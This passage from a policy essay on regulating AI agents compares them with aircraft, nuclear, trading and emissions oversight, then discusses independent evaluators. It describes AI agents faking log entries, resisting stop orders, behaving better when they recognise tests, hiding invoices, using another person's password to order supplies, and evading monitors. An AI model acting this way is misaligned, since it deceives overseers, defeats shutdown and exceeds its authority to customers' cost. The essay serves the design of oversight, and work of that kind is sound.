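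Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, which seems right, at least for the rules on disclosure. The FAA's management was also at fault. The report describes cases in which managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

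The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop activating repeatedly. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA but makes it harder for manufacturers to withhold problems from the agency. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA approves each employee who acts for it, and the law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work.

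Aircraft are easier to regulate than agents in several ways. Two trained pilots sit at the controls. An airline can hardly fly an airliner in secret, so regulators can ground almost the whole fleet. After a crash, investigators can recover recordings that the aircraft's software had no means or reason to falsify. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had to account for log entries that the agents had faked.

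### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a nuclear plant before anyone builds or runs it. The NRC then stations its own inspectors at the site, a practice it began in 1978. These resident inspectors can enter the control room unannounced and see far more than staff in an office could learn from the operator's reports.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had given the Three Mile Island operators a clear warning. After the accident, the NRC put resident inspectors at every operating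 plant, and the industry set up a body to share lessons between plants.

Inspectors on site can also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant. The NRC had inspectors at the plant and had agreed to let the operator delay the relevant inspection by about six weeks. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission. Evaluators inside an AI company would similarly depend on what its staff told them, unless they could run their own tests.

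Caution also has drawbacks. NuScale, an American company, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to get its small reactor design certified. It applied at the end of 2016 and received the certificate in January 2023. By then it wanted to sell a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in 2025. The company would have had to do some of the engineering even without the regulator. But a delay of years in opening a reactor may keep a coal plant running, and the nuclear regulator's accident figures do not include deaths from that plant's pollution.

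In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. An 18-month review would still be far too slow for a purchasing agent whose model changes every two months, since nine newer versions could appear before the decision.

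AI agents could also be far more numerous than reactors. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and they can't be copied overnight as software can. If 400 agent products each ran in 200 hospitals, there would be 80,000 installations. Assigning an inspector to each would take more people than the roughly 60,000 bank examiners that government agencies employed in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count. Resident inspectors are therefore realistic at the few companies that develop the most capable models, but not at hospitals.

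### Automated trading and Knight Capital

Trading software is the closest of the four precedents to the purchasing agent, because it commits a company's money by itself, much faster than staff can check each order.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can contract out some checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.

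The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply and that the review took place. Officials do not approve the trading software.

The rule had applied for about a year when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the loss back nine years:

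1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. It did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
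5. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started to use Power Peg too.

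The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight could have disconnected the system, but it had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not trigger an automatic stop. The main monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Some strategies elsewhere in the firm did shut down automatically once their losses passed a limit.

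The annual certificate had not helped. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was complying. Correct wording would probably have changed little, because the firm's first assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. A vendor's chief executive could certify a purchasing agent's stop controls just as sincerely, even if nobody had checked whether the agent could pay through another account.

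Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The case counts against relying on liability alone. Knight bore the trading loss itself and so had a strong financial reason to prevent it, but it failed to do so because it had not noticed the danger.

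PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises an SEC estimate that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the rule. Including staff, hardware and software, compliance costs the industry roughly $46 million a year, a tenth of Knight's loss. The rule roughly pays for itself if it prevents one such accident every ten years.

The rule works because a broker's orders pass through a connection the broker controls. Knight's router had no other way into the market and did not search for one. A purchasing agent might find and use a colleague's password, or persuade a supplier to accept an order on credit, and a limit at the hospital's bank would not block either purchase.

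### Delegation, changes and stopping

The four systems divide the work differently:

| Field | Who does most of the checking | What a significant change requires | How people stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and devices | The company runs trials, and the FDA judges them | A new application, unless an agreed plan covers the change | Withdrawal from sale |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer's authorised employees, under the FAA | An amended certificate | Cockpit switches, or a grounding order |
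| Nuclear power | The operator, with NRC inspectors on site | An amended licence | Automatic or manual shutdown, followed by cooling |
| Automated trading | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls | The broker's own review | Automatic limits, or disconnection |

All four regulators rely on companies for most of their evidence, and a regulator of AI agents would have to do the same. Such regulation can still work, since air travel became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. Delegation went wrong at Boeing when the people checking the work could keep a bad result within the company. The purchasing agent's testers should therefore send their results to the regulator at the same time as to their managers. The duty to disclose should include results that nobody asked for, such as the agent hiding an invoice during an informal demonstration.

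The regulator should also decide for itself which features are critical. Boeing avoided scrutiny by presenting MCAS as part of a familiar system. A vendor could likewise present an agent's new long-term memory as an improvement to its order history.

Small changes can add up to a different product. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Suppose an agent resists one stop order in 10,000, and each of 12 updates raises that rate by 50%. After the last update, the agent resists about 1.3% of stop orders. A certifier who compared each version only with the previous one, using 3,000 trials each time, could easily miss every increase. Comparing each version with the one the regulator originally approved would probably expose the drift by about the seventh update. Power Peg shows why the vendor should also retest functions that a change was not meant to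 affect, and delete those it no longer uses.

The stop controls on the MAX and at Knight worked, but people didn't know when to use them, much like the riders in Perez's escalator case. Staff need a written rule to stop the system first and diagnose it afterwards. Where seconds matter, an automatic limit is better. The purchasing agent normally spends about $1,250 an hour, so its bank could block all further payments once it had spent $5,000 in an hour. A runaway agent could then lose a tenth of its weekly allowance before the bank stopped it. The limit would sometimes halt a legitimate large order, but the finance director could release it with a phone call.

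People also have to confirm that the agent has stopped. The misleading light at Three Mile Island is a good argument for checking the bank's payment records instead of relying on a "stopped" message in the harness. Returning to an earlier version is not always safe, as Knight discovered. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to an earlier version of a model. Officials should also require recent tests of that version.

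Even a successful shutdown may leave a dangerous process running. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and three cores melted after a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Engineers had planned for the cooling, but not for losing the main and backup power together. A hospital's plan for halting its agent may have the same weakness if the backup list of saline suppliers is stored on the system that staff switch off.

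### Products that cannot recognise an inspector

A drug is as toxic in a trial as it is after approval. MCAS responded to a false sensor reading in the same way no matter who was on board, and Knight's router would have malfunctioned even if SEC officials had been watching. The tests in these fields failed because people tested the wrong conditions, ignored the results or kept them secret. An honest test of the right conditions would have been good evidence about later behaviour.

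This may not hold for an AI agent that can recognise a test. Its vendor could run every test the regulator asked for, report all the results truthfully, and still give a false picture of how the agent behaves in use.

Many drug trials keep both patients and their doctors from knowing who is receiving the real drug, because that knowledge could affect how patients feel and what doctors record. Testers of AI agents have a different problem, because they have to hide the test from the agent itself and can't be sure they have succeeded.

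Regulators have much more experience with manufacturers who recognise inspectors. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy in 2014 after driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted installing the software, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The EU has since added an emissions test on the open road.

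The Volkswagen case supports two of the proposals for agents. The first is unannounced stand-down drills, because measurements in ordinary use exposed a deception that the official test had missed. The second is the power to refuse approval, which was useful even though the approval test had failed to catch the deception, because Volkswagen needed permission to sell its next cars.

Catching an agent this way would be harder than catching Volkswagen. Its cheating diesels polluted whenever someone drove them normally, so researchers needed to test only a few cars. An agent that resists 1% of real stop orders would pass most drills. Investigators could also look for Volkswagen's deception in its software and find the people responsible, but a model can learn in training to behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to or wanted it to.

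Fines and prison sentences have no obvious effect on an agent, but they can deter engineers and executives and make vendors look for problems in the agent. A law modelled on the 2020 aircraft reform could require vendors and developers to disclose any sign that an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, and punish those who conceal it.

The regulator would also have to watch for cheating. A vendor could write a harness that instructs the model to obey every stop order whenever it detects the tester's dummy bank account. An inspector could find that instruction by reading the harness's code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out that the model learned the same behavior in training.

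## Who could do the checking competently and independently

To catch an agent that behaves well only in tests, an inspector needs the model itself, its training records, and staff who can interpret both. The inspector also has to be free to report results that the developer or the government would rather keep quiet. None of the bodies that tested advanced models in 2026 clearly had all of this.

### The American centre

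The US government's AI tester is a small office in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

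The centre can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which would help in checking corrigibility because filters can hide what a model would otherwise do.

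However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Corrigibility is not on the list, although "such as" leaves room for it. The centre must also help guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which gives it a reason to play down any result that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

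AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. NIST's page on the centre gives neither a budget nor a staff number. Spread over 400 agent products, $10 million comes to $25,000 each. If one trial of the hospital's purchasing agent costs $2 in computing, the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a resistance rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $60,000, excluding staff pay. With its present budget, the centre could test a few of the most capable models or check other organisations' testers, but it could not approve agents one by one.

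### The British institute and the EU's AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a budget of about $80 million, going by AP's comparison, and has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also depends on AI companies' goodwill. For one joint project with CAISI, it said, Anthropic and OpenAI provided "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that are not public.

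UK AISI's 2026 findings show that it has a range of skills relevant to checking corrigibility. In July it reported that models had cheated in its evaluations, and described early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. With CAISI, it found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Its September finding on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks came from simulations.

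A November case study by UK AISI found that a test of a monitor can be misleading because of the choice of "attack policy", the rule a simulated rogue agent uses to decide when to misbehave. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the purchasing agent's bad payments when the agent picks them at random, but only 40% when it picks the ones that look most ordinary. A vendor could truthfully report only the 90% figure, even though it came from a test that was too easy.

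An institute that can build such simulations could probably add a stop order to them without much trouble, though none of these findings measures how often agents obey one. Even with its expertise, the institute can have accidents, as it did in July when its own agents took unauthorised actions on the internet.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

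Besides legal power, a checker needs people who can run an agent for a week and understand what it did. The Commission has had some practice through UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, in which several governments aligned their methods for testing agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office's main powers concern general-purpose models, so they would apply more easily to the developer of the hospital's model than to the vendor who wrote the harness.

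### Amodei's proposal and the first evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. The first step he proposed was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, so they could watch a model's training as well as test the finished product. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The other signatories of the White House Accord agreed only to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls, which need not involve anyone working inside the company.

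Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

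METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is a more convincing choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly but can't reveal what was cut.

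Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR also has no power to delay a model's release.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's commitment got off to a bad start. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the truth, an engineer who saw colleagues fired this way may be reluctant to tell an evaluator about a model that hides its actions.

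On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions without its safeguards noticing | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
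| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is close to an assessment of corrigibility. Apollo will look for evidence on four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These cover much of what a stop button test leaves out. But the assessment concerns loyalty to OpenAI and does not examine whether a model would deceive a customer. A model could pass and still hide an invoice from the hospital's finance director.

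thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed employees also saw the announcement as a retreat. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord asks for less.

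### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and AP notes that they can limit an evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator. If an evaluator earns $5 million of its $12 million budget from one developer, a harsh report could cost it 42% of its income. An evaluator that takes no fees avoids this problem but can still lose its access, and a group that studies the most advanced models can do little without access to them.

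There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues compared the usual system, in which factories hired their own auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. The results also may not fully apply to AI agents, because deception is harder to measure than pollution.

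A government could copy all of these arrangements. If the developers of advanced models had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, ten times the American centre's allocation. An official body would assign the evaluators, as California's agencies have proposed for auditors there. The legislature should fix the levy's rate, because if developers could renegotiate it every few years, evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

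More funding would not quickly produce more specialists. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If each of the six companies that signed the Accord had a separate team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total who could recognise a model faking good behaviour. Many people with that skill probably already work for the companies. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked at a laboratory would therefore make evaluators more independent but less competent. A better rule would require new evaluators to sell their shares and not evaluate their former employer's models for a fixed period.

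### What access should be compulsory

A law could start by requiring the access that METR and Apollo have negotiated, including versions of the model saved during training, training records, internal monitoring data, and conversations with staff. Testers should also be able to run the model with its safeguards off, as the American centre often does.

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, for good privacy reasons. This gap matters to the hospital because customer data may be the best evidence of how agents respond to real stop orders. The developer could run a search written by the evaluator and return only counts, for example that agents carried on after 40 of 100,000 stop orders. The evaluator would have to use planted records to check that the developer had run the search properly.

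Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train a model to pass the test. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a privately administered test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. Such methods make it harder for companies to argue that independent testing must expose either their model or the test. They suit lists of questions better than long simulations, such as a simulated hospital that runs for weeks.

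The same source describes four "AI Assurance Levels" that the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published with its case for deep access. A certificate could use levels like these to state how much the evaluator saw. "No resistance in 300 trials" is much stronger evidence if the evaluator also read the training records than if they only sent prompts.

Even complete access would not make the results exact. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. So an evaluator who knows the model thoroughly may still be unable to vouch for the purchasing agent in the vendor's harness.

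### Who should see the findings

As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. The company says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and does not seek to approve the full text.

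The companies have good reason to protect their training methods, because an evaluator could take them to a rival, but the same information may explain a risk. Suppose Apollo learns from an engineer that a training method rewarded a model for hiding failed payments. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that it concerned payments.

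A regulator that received the unredacted report could act on it without revealing the method to competitors. The hospital also needs to know, in plain terms, that the model may conceal failed payments and that the bank should keep separate records. A sensible law would require two versions of the report, a complete one for the regulator and a public one that gives every result relevant to safe use. The evaluator should write both, and someone who does not work for the developer should handle any dispute about redactions.

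### Whether the tester should also enforce

A body that can both test and punish, like the FDA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, doesn't have to persuade another agency to act. But a company may volunteer less information to a tester that can take its product off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes details of their safeguards partly to get help fixing weaknesses, and they might have been more guarded with a regulator.

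CAISI, the American centre, has no enforcement power, but it belongs to a department that does. In June 2026 that department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards could reasonably wonder who else in the department will see the results, and might hold back information. Compulsory access would reduce the harm from this caution, but it could not make engineers volunteer their suspicions.

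Separate bodies can handle testing and enforcement if the enforcer has to respond to the testers' findings. Suppose testers find that the purchasing agent hides invoices in 12 of 300 trials. They would send the finding to the regulator, which would have 30 days to restrict the agent or explain publicly why it had not. This is slower than having one agency do both jobs, so the testers should be able to trigger an emergency review. Separating the jobs also makes a suppressed finding easier to trace, because there is a written record of who received it.

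Government purchasing offers a milder form of enforcement. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through a service called USAi. An agency can refuse to buy an agent that does badly in testing without any licensing law. A public hospital could do the same if it had access to a competent tester.

### Independence from the government

Public funding protects evaluators from AI companies but exposes them to politicians. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, for example, that the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead the American centre in April, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. AP says the department hired Burns and fired him within days. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the director of NIST took over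 as acting head. According to AP, there was still no permanent successor in November.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions reports that Burns lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. If so, the decision can look like either protection against capture, since a former employee might favour Anthropic, or punishment of a company the president's officials disliked. A published conflict-of-interest rule that applied to former employees of every developer would make the two easier to tell apart.

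The administration has given no reason for Fall's resignation, so the resignation alone isn't evidence of pressure. The centre's reporting line is more worrying. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its safety reports had stopped. By mid-November, though, NIST had listed a new publication from the centre on responding to incidents during training and evaluation. But guidance for companies is less likely to embarrass anyone than a report that a named model disobeys.

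AP notes that some people think being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It might also speed up action on an urgent finding. However, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has the job of keeping America in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the AI companies. He may keep the two roles apart, but a law should not rely on him to do so.

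Protections against political pressure differ from those against capture. A levy would not stop a president from firing the director. A fixed term, dismissal only for a stated cause (where the constitution allows it), and a budget set for several years would help. Publication could be automatic after 60 days unless a minister or cabinet secretary signed a public order to delay it. The British institute would need similar safeguards because ministers can redirect it and its access depends largely on American companies.

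### Federal, state and foreign checks

Having several governments test the same model can make a bad result harder to suppress. Suppose three testers each have a 20% chance of suppressing a bad result under political pressure. If the pressures are independent, all three suppress it only 0.8% of the time. In practice the pressures are partly linked, because the US government can pressure an allied government as well as its own staff, and a developer can threaten to delay its product in any country that publishes the result.

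For this to work, the testers need shared methods and some separate tests. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that British and American officials can combine their work, at least when the developer is Chinese. The testers could share the basic shutdown test and each keep a private set of tests for concealment. If all three governments ran the same 3,000 trials, they would mostly duplicate each other's work, and a model that recognised one government's test would also recognise the others.

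State and local bodies could then concentrate on the product. California's auditors might check the vendor's harness against a federal or foreign report on the model, and the hospital's regulator could inspect its drills and backup suppliers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told AP that a test which looks only at whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. Similarly, a test that looks only at whether saline arrived on time would miss that the agent used someone else's password to order it.

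This division requires a law that lets states examine agents and use the federal findings. If Congress barred states from auditing agents but didn't give a federal body the duty and money to do it, the companies would go back to choosing their own examiners. A foreign certificate would be a poor substitute for a domestic audit at the hospital, because the foreign tester might never have seen the harness, and the finance director would have no right to ask the tester why the agent passed.
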